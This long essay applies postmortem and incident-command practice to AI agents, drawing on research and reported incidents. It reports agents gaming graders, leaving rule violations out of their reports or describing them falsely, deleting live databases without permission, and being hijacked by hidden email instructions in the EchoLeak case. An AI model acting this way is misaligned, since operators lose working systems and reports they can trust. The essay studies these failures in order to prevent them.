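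*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that a model willing to deceive the grader of its work may still be honest with the grader of its confession. Suppose a model has a 10 percent chance of solving a hard programming task honestly and a 50 percent chance of tricking the grader, so cheating earns more reward. In the confession, a lie might again work half the time, but the truth is easy to prove because the model can point to where it cheated. Honesty therefore earns more reward if the grader accepts honest confessions more than half the time.

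One experiment trained a model using a grader that was bad at counting words. The model had to write sentences of set lengths, and it learned to add false word counts after them, which the grader tended to accept. The same grader scored the model's confessions, but they still became more accurate during training, until the model reported nearly every failure.

In OpenAI's stress tests, the model broke an instruction and then failed to confess in an average of 4.4 percent of all cases, so the share of violations that went unconfessed must have been higher. Most of the missing confessions involved ambiguous instructions or errors the model had not detected. This limits what confessions can add to a postmortem, since postmortems mostly deal with honest mistakes, which often have the same causes. Barak and colleagues also point out that a confession follows a fixed format and may omit problems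 that nobody thought to ask about.

A more serious doubt is whether confessions will work with stronger models. A grader can easily check an admission, but checking a claim that nothing went wrong is about as hard as checking the original work. The better a model gets at predicting which false claims will pass, the less it gains by confessing. OpenAI calls its work a proof of concept and has not yet trained confessions at large scale. In *Spilling the Beans*, a 2026 machine-learning conference paper, models trained to admit factual mistakes when asked also learned to admit hidden objectives in simulated work. This result is somewhat encouraging, but it doesn't show what a more capable model would do.

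### An honest account can still be wrong

Even an agent that hides nothing may not be able to explain its own action. Its memory of an event usually lasts only as long as the session, whereas an engineer still remembers an outage the next morning. A new copy of the agent that receives the log afterwards knows little more about why the agent acted than any other reader does, but it will still produce a fluent explanation in the first person.

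Models are generally poor at describing their own behavior. *AgentHabit* (2026) asked 14 models to choose the option that best described how they usually act in certain situations. Their choices matched their observed behavior 50.9 percent of the time, compared with 33.3 percent for random guessing. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), models' direct predictions of their own behavior had an average correlation of only 0.04 with what they did, and the models understated their harmful behavior. Ozer and Nti found that GPT-5.6 Sol turned down the shortcut in all 200 hypothetical dilemmas but cheated in 103 of 120 programming tasks.

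These studies tested self-knowledge in the abstract, which may be harder for a model than explaining one action when it can read the log. The reasoning that an agent wrote before it acted is probably better evidence than an explanation it writes later. But *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) cautions that this reasoning does not always reflect what produced the action. Investigators can draw hypotheses from both the reasoning and the later explanation and then test those hypotheses, which they could hardly ever do with a person.

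### Running the incident again

Investigators can closely recreate the situation in which an agent made a mistake. They can restore the files and messages it had, then run it many times, changing one thing at a time to see what affects its decision. They can't do the same with an engineer, who remembers the outage, so they can't test whether a clearer screen would have changed the engineer's decision that night.

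Lee and colleagues did this on a large scale. They ran each task twice, once with the rule in an internal document and once with it in the user's request. Under the same pressure to finish, the violation rate was 43.6 percent for rules in documents and 8.5 percent for rules in the request. Agents most often said they broke a rule because the user wanted the task done. That reason applied equally to both versions, so it can't explain the fivefold difference. Only the comparison showed how much the rule's location mattered.

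Investigators can test a proposed diagnosis in the same way. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, collected 62 failed runs from a simulated online shop, where agents had to pay compensation, handle product recalls and record damaged stock. A diagnosing model read each failed run and named one step and a better action for it. The software restored the shop to its state just before that step, made the substitution and let the original agent continue, five times over. The score was

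repair = success rate with the new action − success rate with the original action

The second term serves as a control, like the placebo in a drug trial. When the software picked steps at random and repeated the agent's own action, the agent then succeeded in 27.7 percent of cases. Without the subtraction, a worthless diagnosis would have been credited with those recoveries.

Grok 4.7 scored highest of the 13 models that diagnosed failures, with 51.3 points, but the sample was too small to establish that it was better than the others. Of the 62 failures, five were not repaired by any model. GPT-6.1 Sol was good at diagnosing failures afterwards but scored 14.5 points lower when it had to watch the same runs live and step in at the right moment, so a model that writes good postmortems may supervise live runs poorly.

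In a related method, *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) has the agent redo a step many times instead of writing a better action for it. It then measures how much the results change, which shows how much they depended on that step.

This is easiest in a simulation, where the shop always responds to the same action in the same way and the software checks that it has restored every detail. In a live company, customers have placed new orders since the incident, other firms have changed their tools, and the developer may have withdrawn the model. Investigators can still rebuild much of the situation in a copy if somebody saved the right information.

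### Which agent, and which step

When several agents work together, the log can run to hundreds of messages, and the agent that delivered the wrong answer may only have repeated another agent's error. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) defines an error as decisive if correcting that one action would have turned the failure into a success. If a run contains several decisive errors, the failure is attributed to the earliest.

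To find out how well models could locate such errors, three experts first labeled 184 failures from 127 agent systems. This took them about 84 hours in total, and each was unsure about 15 to 30 percent of their own labels. In many cases several agents had made mistakes, and the experts had to judge which was the most serious. Models then tried to reproduce the labels and did badly. Later methods have done much better:

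| Study | Test | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, 2025 | Who&When | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Deng and colleagues, 2026 | Who&When | 72.3% | 52.7% |
| Deng and colleagues, 2026 | Who&When Pro (text only) | 85.4% | 80.3% |

In *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a model first maps which steps used the results of which earlier steps. It then marks suspicious steps and traces where each error came from and what it affected. In one case, an agent fetched a ranking of films, another overlooked one of them when comparing two lists, and the final answer was five films instead of six. Using the map, the model traced the error to the comparison. Much of the improvement comes from the method, because the same underlying model found only 17.9 percent of the decisive steps when it read the whole log at once.

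The figures for Who&When Pro need more caution because its failures were made by inserting errors into runs, which can leave traces. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) reports that in one part of the test, picking the last step that contains any reasoning finds the error 99.7 percent of the time. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports a similar weakness in two sets of customer-service runs, where always naming the final step was right 88 and 96 percent of the time. A tool that scores 80 percent on such a test may do much worse on a company's own incidents.

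Naming a single step also leads investigators back to looking for one root cause. Microsoft's serious cloud incidents usually had more than one contributing factor, and nothing suggests that failures in agent teams have fewer. If one agent misreads a figure and two others pass it on unchecked, correcting the misreading would save that run, but the missing checks would still let the next error through. The decisive step is a good place to start a postmortem, but investigators then need to ask why nothing later in the run caught the error.

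### What an incident report should contain

Ezell and colleagues sort the causes of agent incidents into three groups. System factors include the model's training, its standing instructions and the software that connects it to its tools. Contextual factors are the task, the tools and the information the agent had to work with. Cognitive errors are failures to observe, understand, decide or act correctly, a label that they use for visible behavior without assuming that an agent thinks as a person does. To tell these causes apart, investigators need information that outsiders seldom have:

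| | In the incident report | Kept for investigators |
|---|---|---|
| Activity | Relevant parts of the log, with private details removed | Complete inputs, outputs and written reasoning, with times |
| System | Exact version of the model and software, and settings such as random seeds | Records of every change, and secure access to the same version |
| Tools | Each tool's version, what it allows and what access it requires | Every attempted action and error, how the agent got access, and the tool's state before and after |

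One example is EchoLeak, a weakness in Microsoft 365 Copilot. Researchers showed that an email with hidden instructions could make the assistant reveal confidential data. Public information shows that Copilot's filters missed the instructions, but not whether the model mistook them for a request from its user or recognized them as foreign and complied anyway. These errors might need different repairs, and only the logs could show which one occurred.

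Looking beyond the model in a postmortem is worthwhile because many faults lie elsewhere. *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (Shah, Morovati and colleagues, 2026) examined 385 faults from 40 open-source agent projects. The most common root causes were mismatched data formats (28.0 percent) and changes in software the projects depended on (21.9 percent). The study covers bugs that developers reported and fixed, not a sample of accidents, but its results are a reason not to assume that the model's judgment was at fault.

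Few public records come close to this standard. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) catalogs 487 events involving agents. In 336 of them, a generative AI agent took the action, and only 81 of those caused actual harm. Many of the others were demonstrations by researchers, so the catalog can't show how often agents cause harm in use. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) adds that collecting reports does not reduce risk on its own, and that the analysis of AI incidents is still at an early stage. Developers have begun to publish more. In August 2026, OpenAI released a technical report on an incident involving its agents, alongside an outside investigation.

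### Twenty-two postmortems from one system

The most detailed public series of agent postmortems covers a personal AI assistant. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes the assistant, which runs on a single Mac, carries out about 40 scheduled jobs and sends Wu the results through messaging apps. It had 4,286 automated tests and 827 further checks. Over eight weeks in the spring of 2026, Wu wrote postmortems of 22 silent failures, during which every automated indicator stayed green. The failures went unnoticed for between 13 hours and 60 days.

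Wu's procedure required a full account of the causal chain before anyone attempted a fix. Each postmortem had to identify what triggered the failure, what design flaw spread it, and what hid it until somebody noticed. He then sorted the failures by how they had escaped notice:

- In eight, somebody had skipped an operating step, or a diagnostic tool was itself blocked and its empty output looked normal.
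- In five, some layer of software discarded an error or removed the information about its cause.
- In four, the code relied on a false assumption about how other parts were set up.
- In four, a model turned an error into a convincing false account.
- In one, the Mac behaved differently from the computer used for development.

The false accounts have no real counterpart in ordinary software. In one case, a malformed character caused a request to fail, and the error messages ended up in a file where the next job expected research notes. The model assigned to find trends in the file wrote a confident analysis of a nonexistent crisis at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and the system sent it to Wu as a routine report. Wu calls such failures "fail-plausible". He kept this one from recurring mainly by making a small change that kept error messages out of the data.

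A person reading the output found roughly 70 percent of the silent failures, for example because a summary seemed shallow or never arrived. The automated tests found few, partly because Wu left out any failure that they caught. Still, the share found by reading is striking in a system with thousands of checks, and Wu now sets aside half an hour a week to read the output as an ordinary user would.

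He also reviewed the first 15 incidents to see what his main set of checks had contributed. They had prevented none of the incidents and had given a partial warning of two. In 12 cases, nobody had thought to check for that kind of problem. The checks added after each incident at least partly blocked a repeat in 13 of the 15 cases. Wu concludes that checks protect a system against its past failures and can't be expected to predict new ones.

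Lessons lasted better as automated checks than as single repairs. Wu fixed one bug, a missing line of code, in a single place, and two days later an automated tool introduced the same bug in eight others. When he turned a lesson into a program that scanned the entire system for that type of fault, he recorded no recurrence, although he had only weeks to watch for one. Sixty-seven of the checks had been running empty code for months and passing every time. Wu noticed only when he broke something on purpose and no alarm went off, and he now tests every new check that way.

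The study covers one system with one operator over eight weeks, so its percentages may not apply elsewhere, and the 70 percent may reflect how closely Wu reads his messages. Wu classified the failures with Claude, which had also helped to build the system, write the postmortems and draft the paper, so the classification was not independent. They also relied partly on their own judgment to decide whether the new checks would block a repeat. The study leaves out any failures that nobody had noticed by the time it ended.

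Wu's experience with Claude also bears on who should write a postmortem. He found that Claude tended to match symptoms to plausible fixes very quickly. It tried five "fixes" in a row for one problem that copying a single file would have solved. Requiring the causal chain first was largely a response to this habit. The requirement resembles Etsy's rule that people hold back suggestions until they have gone through the timeline.

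### Operator, agent or permissions

In mid-December 2025, a cost-management service at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, went down for 13 hours. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarizes the Financial Times's account, which relied on four people familiar with the matter. Engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make certain changes, and it chose to delete and rebuild the environment it was working on. Kiro had the same permissions as the engineer using it, and the change did not need the usual approval from a second person. The Financial Times also reported another outage involving a different Amazon agent.

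Amazon replied that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said the event affected one service in one of its 39 regions, and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. It called the report of a second event affecting AWS entirely false. Amazon also told the Financial Times that the engineer had broader permissions than expected, and that Kiro asks for authorization by default before it acts. Afterwards Amazon made peer review mandatory for access to live systems.

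Amazon's statement doesn't deny that Kiro deleted the environment, and the Financial Times also reported that the permissions were too broad. The two accounts disagree about which fact to call the cause, but a postmortem doesn't have to settle that. Investigators can ask what would have happened if one factor had been different. Kiro could not have deleted anything, whatever it had decided, if the permissions had been narrower or a second reviewer had objected. Amazon's remedy addresses these safeguards.

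Amazon's claim that the agent made no difference is harder to assess. An engineer with the same permissions could have deleted the environment, but the claim depends on whether an engineer given the same problem would have been as likely as Kiro to do so. Amazon could test this by giving Kiro the task many times in a copy of the system and asking several engineers how they would have handled it. Its public statement gives no such results, and it has not published its internal postmortem.

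"User error" is also a first story in Dekker and his colleagues' sense. It blames an engineer who used a company tool with permissions the company had granted. Amazon has a reason to prefer that version because it sells Kiro, just as a critic of AI might prefer to blame only the agent's decision. Both versions leave out why the usual second approval wasn't required.

### A confession and a deleted database

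In April 2026, an agent erased the live database of PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental businesses. *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized* (Mallett, 2026) reports that the deletion took nine seconds. The agent, a coding tool called Cursor running on Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task when it found a mismatch in login credentials and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume. PocketOS was down for 30 hours, and its customers temporarily lost access to bookings and records. The company recovered the data two days later.

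The deletion resembles the one at GitLab in 2017, where an engineer also destroyed data while trying to repair something else. In both cases, the length of the outage depended on what copies of the data existed. GitLab's engineer could explain that he had mistaken one server for the other, which pointed to an unclear command prompt. But when PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, asked the agent to explain, it instead listed the safety rules it had broken and wrote that it should have asked first or found a harmless solution.

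The agent's confession is also a first story, though it reads as frank. It mostly lists things the agent should have done, a pattern that Allspaw and colleagues warn comes from hindsight. It doesn't explain why an agent on a routine task could delete the live database. Crane himself blamed the wider industry for connecting agents to live systems faster than it builds safeguards. To learn more from the agent, investigators would have to give it the same task in a copy of the system and vary the credentials, the wording of the rules and the available tools.

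### Where a lesson can be stored

The engineer who deletes a database will probably be more careful for years. An agent learns nothing from the event unless somebody changes its instructions, its stored notes, its permissions, the tests around it or the model itself. Companies also replace their models often, and not every change survives that:

| Where the lesson goes | After a change of model |
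|---|---|
| Instructions | The text remains, but the new model may follow it more or less closely |
| Memory | Notes remain if the company stores them outside the model, with uncertain effect |
| Permissions | Limits remain as long as the new model works through the same accounts |
| Tests | Tests remain, but may miss the new model's failures |
| Retraining | The lesson is lost unless the developer trains it into the new model too |

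Instructions are the quickest safeguard to change and the least dependable. The agent at PocketOS already had a rule against destructive actions without permission. In Lee and colleagues' tests, the share of runs in which a model broke a documented rule under pressure ranged from 1.0 percent for GLM 5.3 to 89.7 percent for gpt-oss-120b. The same instructions could therefore become far less effective if a company switched from GLM 5.3 to gpt-oss-120b. Putting the most important rules in the request itself, instead of a document the agent has to look up, should help.

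Memory can pass on more detail. When Deng and colleagues fed their diagnoses into a system that turns past runs into written skills, accuracy on later tasks rose by 6 to 15 percentage points compared with the same system without the diagnoses. But stored notes can do harm. One of the false accounts in Wu's study began with an old alert left in the chat history, and Vaid found that labeling a cheat as rejected did little to protect agents that saw it. A note for agents should therefore describe the right action and leave out a worked example of the wrong one.

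Permissions work whether or not the model follows its instructions, so they are the most durable safeguard against actions that nobody can undo. They still need maintenance. In 52 of the 178 violations that Lee and colleagues examined, the agent found the normal path blocked and used an emergency option meant for other situations. A company that closes one path after an incident should also look for such exceptions, and a more capable model may find some that its predecessor missed.

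Retraining a model can change every copy of it at once, including copies at companies that never had the incident. Only the developer, or a company able to train the weights itself, can retrain the model. A customer who switches to another supplier's model loses the benefit of that retraining.

Tests carry over to new models most easily, especially if a company saves each incident as a situation it can run again, with the same files, tools and permissions. It can then test every new model on old incidents before giving it live work. The company will need to keep adding incidents, because new models don't fail in the same places. Canale and Soulis gave a stronger agent 210 attempts at tasks like those that had defeated a weaker one. Only three of its failures recurred consistently enough to study, and even those mostly disappeared on replay. Passing all the old tests shows that a new model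 avoids its predecessor's mistakes, but somebody still has to read its output to find new ones.

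## Incident command, for people and for teams of agents

During an outage, several people or agents may be working on the same system at once, and somebody has to keep them from undoing or worsening one another's repairs. Incident command gives this job to one person, the incident commander.

### From wildfires to software

In 1970, wildfires in California killed 16 people in 13 days, destroyed 700 structures and burned more than half a million acres. FIRESCOPE's *Some Highlights of the Evolution of the Incident Command System* reports that the fire agencies tried to cooperate but had trouble communicating and coordinating. Congress funded the FIRESCOPE research program in 1971 to solve the problem, and by 1976 its member agencies had agreed on common terms and procedures, which became the Incident Command System. Responders at the first large fire officially run this way, in 1978, went back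 to the old system after three days because newcomers were so hard to train, according to the Peninsula Clarion's *Refuge Notebook incident command system adapts to record setting wildfires*. Fire agencies across the United States had adopted the new system by the mid-1980s.

The Incident Command System divides a response into command, operations, planning, logistics, and finance/administration. Every agency uses the same titles for the same jobs, so a crew from another county can join a fire and know whom to report to.

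Gregory Bigley and Berkeley group co-founder Karlene Roberts (2001) studied why a fire department using incident command adapted so fast despite a hierarchy that looks rigid on paper. They found that commanders add and remove parts of the hierarchy as a fire grows or shrinks, and that firefighters switch roles as the work requires. Decisions can pass to whoever has the relevant expertise while the formal ranks stay the same. If a plan fails, the crew can pull back and reorganize around a new one. Standard roles make these changes quicker because everyone already knows what a new position involves.

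We can learn from one fire department how incident command works, but not how often it succeeds. Moynihan writes in *From Forest Fires to Hurricane Katrina* that it succeeded in forest fires and seemingly failed in the response to Katrina, though none of the official reviews afterwards questioned the basic approach.

### One outage, told twice

Google's *Managing Incidents*, a chapter of its 2016 book, adapts the system to software and describes four roles:

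- The incident commander holds the overall picture, assigns the work and keeps every job that nobody else has taken on.
- The operations lead works on the repair with a team, and only this team may change the system.
- The communications lead sends regular updates to the responders and to everyone else with a stake in the outage.
- The planning lead files bugs, orders dinner, arranges handovers and records how the system has departed from its normal state, so that someone can reverse the changes later.

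The chapter describes an imaginary outage twice. In the first version, Mary, the engineer on call, sees three of five data centers stop serving traffic, which overloads the other two. She rolls back the latest release, without effect. She phones Josephine, who wrote most of the code and is in a time zone where it is 3:30 a.m. Vice presidents demand to know when the service will be back and suggest irrelevant changes. Without telling Mary, Josephine calls Malcolm, who thinks he can make the remaining servers more efficient. He deploys his change immediately, and the servers restart and crash.

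Everyone is trying to help, but Mary is too absorbed in the repair to tell anyone what is happening, and nobody knows what the others are doing.

In the second version, Mary asks a colleague, Sabrina, to take command as soon as the second data center fails. Sabrina sends the updates, so the vice presidents leave Mary alone. With Mary's agreement, Sabrina brings in Josephine, and tells her and another volunteer to put Mary's requests first and report anything else they do. Undoing the release fails again, but this time the team records the failure where everyone can see it. At 6 p.m. the team hands over to an office abroad, which resolves the problem by the next morning.

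Google considers keeping a live incident document the commander's most important duty. Several people can edit it at once, and the most important information stays at the top. Newcomers can read it instead of interrupting the people working on the incident. The document should not depend on the service that is down, so the engineers who run Google Docs keep theirs in another product.

Handovers are equally explicit. The outgoing commander says, "You're now the incident commander, okay?" and stays on the line until the other person firmly accepts. The team then tells everyone else who is in charge. One Google team declares an incident if the repair needs a second team, if customers can see the outage, or if the problem remains unsolved after an hour of concentrated analysis. Google would rather declare an incident too early than set up incident command hours into a growing problem.

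Google says that preparing and practicing this process shortened its average time to recovery, but gives no figures. The story of Mary illustrates the argument well, but Google invented both endings.

### When the commander can't keep up

In *The Secret Lives of SREs*, a talk on 62 incidents at four organizations, Laura Maguire (2020) argues that incident command can slow repairs.

In an outage described in her 2019 article for ACM Queue, five engineers were checking logs about a minute after the first user complained. In less than seven minutes they had proposed eight explanations and discarded five. By the tenth minute, ten people were responding, and they had contacted 4,700 users and the support teams of three other services. A commander who follows all of this closely has little time to direct anyone, but their understanding soon becomes outdated if they concentrate on directing. The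 commander's speed then limits the speed of the whole response.

Adding people to an incident also takes time and effort. Somebody has to identify the missing skills, find a person who has them, wait for an answer, arrange access and explain what has happened so far. Experts with rare skills often arrive late, when the others have the least time to brief them. The chat log contains everything, but a newcomer has to scroll through it to learn which explanations haven't been ruled out.

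Responders often get around an overloaded commander by opening private channels. Maguire's dissertation calls this the Allspaw-Collins effect, after the two engineers who first noticed it (Surfing Complexity, *The Allspaw-Collins effect*, 2023). A side channel lets a few people think without interruption, but everyone else loses track of their progress. Maguire considers side channels a sensible adaptation, though companies tend to treat them as a lack of discipline and try to ban them after the outage. Maguire would let small groups split off as long as someone reports their progress to the rest.

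In the slides for her talk *How Many Is Too Much?*, Maguire told the audience that they would probably want to rethink the need for an incident commander. She is more moderate in her article, where she accepts that the role may suit slow or predictable incidents with few people involved. By 2023, in *An Organizational Response to Incidents*, she was arguing for better training for followers, who outnumber commanders.

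Defenders of the role can reply that an overloaded commander has not delegated enough. NFCC's *Organisation at an incident*, guidance for British fire services, recommends limiting how many people report to each supervisor to prevent such overload. The commander can delegate authority but remains accountable. Google similarly lets a commander split off part of the work as a smaller incident with its own leader. Maguire's cases also can't show how the same outages would have gone without a commander.

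Google's story shows a danger of side channels, because Josephine's call to Malcolm led to a change that took down the remaining servers. The call did no harm until Malcolm acted on it, so a team could let small groups investigate privately, as Maguire wants, but still require every change to go through the operations lead.

### Who may change the system

Agents may need some of an incident commander's functions more than people do, and others less. An agent can read a long chat log in seconds and doesn't get tired, which removes some of the load on a human commander. But it can work with only a limited amount of text at once, and copies of the same model may all make the same mistake.

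Teams of agents probably need a single authority over changes more than teams of people do. Ten agents could make ten changes within seconds, before any of them had seen the effect of the first. If the service then recovered, nobody would know which change to keep.

The rule is also easier to enforce with agents. Malcolm had access to the live system, so only his own restraint could have stopped him. Operators can give one agent the credentials to change the system and let the others read and suggest. A lock service like Google's Chubby could pass the right to make changes from one agent to the next. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) points out that agent teams face problems that computer scientists have studied for decades in networks of machines. Unlike those machines, agents communicate in ordinary language, which can be ambiguous, so a lock that only one agent can hold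 is safer than a message in which an agent announces that it is taking over.

A lock prevents conflicting changes, but the agent that holds it can still make a harmful change, so operators also need the permission limits and approvals from the previous sections.

### A manager and eight coders

A commander also divides up the work and keeps the overall picture. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the best evidence on how this works with agents. It compared single agents with teams of nine, in which a manager split a programming task into eight parts and gave one to each coder. The manager could read all the files but not edit them, and the coders could not message one another. As in an incident response, one member kept the overall picture, assigned the work and left others to do it.

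In one task, the agents built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a deadly reaction to infection. They had records of 400 patients to learn from, and the researchers tested the program on 100 others, 28 of whom had sepsis. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 percent of the cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and sending one home cost $500. Catching 95 percent of the cases meant treating at least 27 patients, which brought the average to at least $1,445, so the agents had to decide which goal to give up.

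Teams sacrificed the patients far more often than single agents did. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, teams caught 59 percentage points fewer sepsis cases. The gap was 36 points for Claude Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 5 for Opus 4.1 and about 1 for Sonnet 4.6. In a second task, agents recommended news articles and had to choose between avoiding misinformation and attracting readers. On this task Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, 3 points, and the other models' gaps were 12 to 17 points. An operator therefore can't predict how a team will behave from tests of a single agent, or even from tests of the same team on another task.

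Srinivasan and colleagues had another model read the transcripts. In the sepsis task, teams of Mythos Preview agents were less likely than single agents to try the finished program on real data, less likely to discover that it missed patients, and less likely to try to fix it when they did. Each coder tended to stay within its assigned part. The researchers call this diffusion of responsibility, a term from research on bystanders who fail to help in an emergency because others are present.

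They then changed how the teams worked. A safety lead was a coder with responsibility for the finished program and the power to edit any file. A safety document was a statement of the safety requirements that the manager wrote before dividing up the work. The table gives gains over the ordinary team in percentage points, across all five models:

| Change | More sepsis cases caught | Share of that gain explained by testing, discovering and repairing | Less misinformation |
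|---|---|---|---|
| One agent instead of a team | 24.1 | 84% | 12.4 |
| Group chat | 12.5 (not significant) | 74% | 4.3 |
| Safety lead | 26.4 | 76% | 1.5 (not significant) |
| Safety document | 15.2 | 6% | 5.3 |
| Safety lead and document | 31.8 | 62% | 8.5 |

The lead and the document together were the most reliable remedy. The lead seems to have worked mainly by getting someone to test and repair the whole program, while the document seems to have made the coders more cautious in their own parts. The lead alone did almost nothing to counter misinformation. Group chat helped some models but not others.

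Having agents review one another's work did not reliably close the gap, even when they were told to consider the safety of the whole system. Neither did telling every coder that it was personally responsible for safety, or requiring coders to report concerns to the manager. The failure of the reporting requirement is the most relevant to incident command, because a commander relies on roughly that kind of reporting. A concern can reach the commander only if somebody has looked for a problem, and these coders seldom looked beyond their own parts.

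Google argues that clearly separate roles give people more freedom because they don't have to second-guess their colleagues, but the agents in these experiments needed to second-guess one another more. An agent team handling an outage should therefore include a member that checks the whole service as a user would and has the authority to act on what it finds. Because only the operations team may change the system, this member is best placed on that team. A lead with only a veto might also work, but reviewers in these experiments could already withhold approval from each part, and that wasn't enough.

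The study is a limited guide to outages. Its agents were all Claude models, and they were building software rather than restoring a failing service. A higher safety score also isn't always better, since a program that treats everyone catches every case of sepsis. Srinivasan and colleagues use the single agent's choice as their standard. They assigned the changes to teams at random, so they can conclude that the changes caused the total gains, but the shares attributed to behaviors such as testing and repairing are only correlational. For misinformation, those two behaviors explained 16 percent of the difference between single agents and teams.

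A third set of tests suggests that the lead is also useful outside programming. Teams of Claude Opus 4.1 agents wrote consulting proposals, some for clients with dubious aims such as getting around sanctions. When the researchers added an ethics lead from outside the chain of command, the teams' proposals scored higher on ethics than a single agent's.

### Does a coordinator contain errors or spread them?

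A coordinator that sees everyone's work can catch mistakes, but it can also pass one on to the whole team. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) models the benefit. Suppose n agents each do one part of a task, each makes an error with probability p, and any error that survives ruins the result. If the coordinator catches a share d of the errors, the chance of failure is

1 − (1 − p(1 − d))^n

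If eight agents each have a 5 percent chance of error and nobody checks their work, the task fails 34 percent of the time. If the coordinator catches three quarters of the errors, the task fails about 10 percent of the time.

This assumes that the errors are independent and that the coordinator is equally good at catching all of them. If the coordinator runs on the same model as the workers, it may share their misreading, and d could be close to zero for an error they all make.

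*From Local Errors to System Failures* (2026) reports that false information did much more damage to teams of question-answering agents when every agent received it. Accuracy fell by 16 to 27 percentage points when the false information was in the task description that all the agents shared, and by about 2 to 4 points when only one agent received it. Every responder also reads the incident document, so one wrong entry at the top could mislead a whole team of agents. Each entry should link to the evidence for it, and it may be worth having one agent investigate without reading the document.

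*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of organizing agents across 260 combinations of model, team design and test, using nine models and six sets of tasks. Single agents and teams had equal computing budgets. Teams whose members worked separately amplified errors 17.2 times, compared with 7.8 times for decentralized teams whose members debated as equals and 4.4 times for teams with a coordinator.

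These figures estimate how much extra work coordination failures caused, not how often teams failed. Single agents failed at 53 percent of the tasks and teams of separate workers at 63 percent, so the teams failed 1.2 times as often, not 17 times. Across team designs, Kim and colleagues put this ratio at about 1.1 to 1.3. Once they accounted for other features of the coordination, error amplification did not predict how well a team performed.

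Which design did better depended on the task. Here are the teams' scores relative to a single agent's:

| Tasks | With a coordinator | Decentralized |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +80.8% | +74.5% |
| Web browsing | +0.2% | +9.2% |
| Office work | −1.2% | +5.6% |
| Software repair | −3.1% | −5.4% |
| Planning in a game | −50.3% | −41.5% |

Financial analysis splits into parts that agents can research at the same time. In the planning game, each step depends on the one before, so dividing the work only added messages. An outage may include both kinds of work. Agents can check eight possible causes in parallel, but they have to carry out the steps of a repair in order. It would make sense to use many agents to find the fault and one to fix it.

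The sixth set of tasks, which includes system administration, is the closest to repairing a service. Teams with a coordinator scored 19 percent below a single agent on it, though each combination covered only 20 tasks. By Kim and colleagues' measure, teams with a coordinator needed 3.9 times the budget of a single agent, and decentralized teams needed 3.6 times. Maguire's hidden costs of coordination therefore exist for agents too, and operators can see them in their bills. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may coordinate better.

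*From Spark to Fire* (2026) reports a result that seems to favor decentralized teams. Errors spread quickly through teams built around a hub and more slowly through decentralized ones. The paper approximates the early spread as

s(t+1) ≈ ((1 − δ)I + βA) s(t)

Here s(t) lists how likely each agent is to hold the error in round t, and I is the identity matrix. A records who communicates with whom, β is the rate at which the error passes along a link, and δ is the rate at which agents correct it. In a team with one coordinator and eight workers, an error initially spreads eight times as fast from the coordinator as from a worker, because the coordinator can mislead all eight workers in the next round, while a worker can mislead only the coordinator.

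The two studies are compatible because a coordinator limits errors if it checks incoming work and spreads them if it forwards the work unexamined. Checking also has to lead to action. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) traces 95 failed runs and finds a median of five steps between an error and its first visible symptom. In one system, Magentic-One, the coordinator keeps a running ledger that flags when agents are stuck in a loop. Some agent noticed trouble in 41 percent of that system's failed runs, but no effective response followed. In 90 percent of them, the record contained evidence against the mistaken belief, but no agent used it.

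Only a few experiments compare team designs on incident response itself. In *AutoBnB-RAG* (Liu and Anwar, 2025), teams of five agents played a card game about a cyberattack, with ten turns to uncover four hidden steps. Centralized teams won 15 of 60 games and decentralized teams won 18 of 60, which is no real difference. Letting the teams search a collection of invented incident reports helped far more, raising the average win rate across eight team designs from 27 to 54 percent. With the reports, centralized teams won 37 games and decentralized teams won 28, a gap that could be due to chance. The game uses dice and the agents ran on GPT-4o, an old model, so the results are weak evidence about live outages, but they suggest that an archive of past incidents may matter more to a team of agents than who leads it.

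### Messages from outside

Human teams have a communications lead mostly so that engineers can focus on the incident. Agents can draft a separate update for every audience in seconds, so they have less need for the role on that account, but the role has another use.

Mary could ignore a vice president's message telling her to increase the page size, but an agent might treat the same message as an instruction. The EchoLeak demonstration showed that an outsider could hide instructions in an ordinary email. The agent that reads outside messages should therefore be unable to change the system and should only pass on facts for the operations agents to verify.

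Outgoing messages also need care. Wu's assistant turned a few error messages into a confident report of a crisis that never happened, and a similar report to customers during an outage would be much worse. It is safest to take figures such as the number of affected users directly from the monitoring system and have a person approve anything public.

### Handing command to a person

One agent can give another its complete record of an incident, but the record of a long incident may be too large for an agent to work with all at once, and a summary leaves things out. Kim and colleagues identify this loss of information as a basic disadvantage of teams compared with a single agent that remembers everything it has done. A commanding agent should write its handover while it can still work with the whole record.

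Handing over to a person is harder. Google's rules for human commanders, and the ways in which agents' reports go wrong, suggest what the agent should provide:

- what users are experiencing now, and whether it is getting better or worse
- every change the agents have made, and how to reverse each one
- anything still running, such as a half-finished data transfer
- which explanations the agents have ruled out, with the evidence, and which remain
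- which agents can still change the system, and how to stop them
- the next decision, the deadline for it, and what will happen if nobody makes it

The person needs the list of changes most urgently. Without it, they might restart a server that an agent had deliberately shut down. Software should compile this list from the logs, because Lee and colleagues found that agents often left rule violations out of their final reports or described them falsely.

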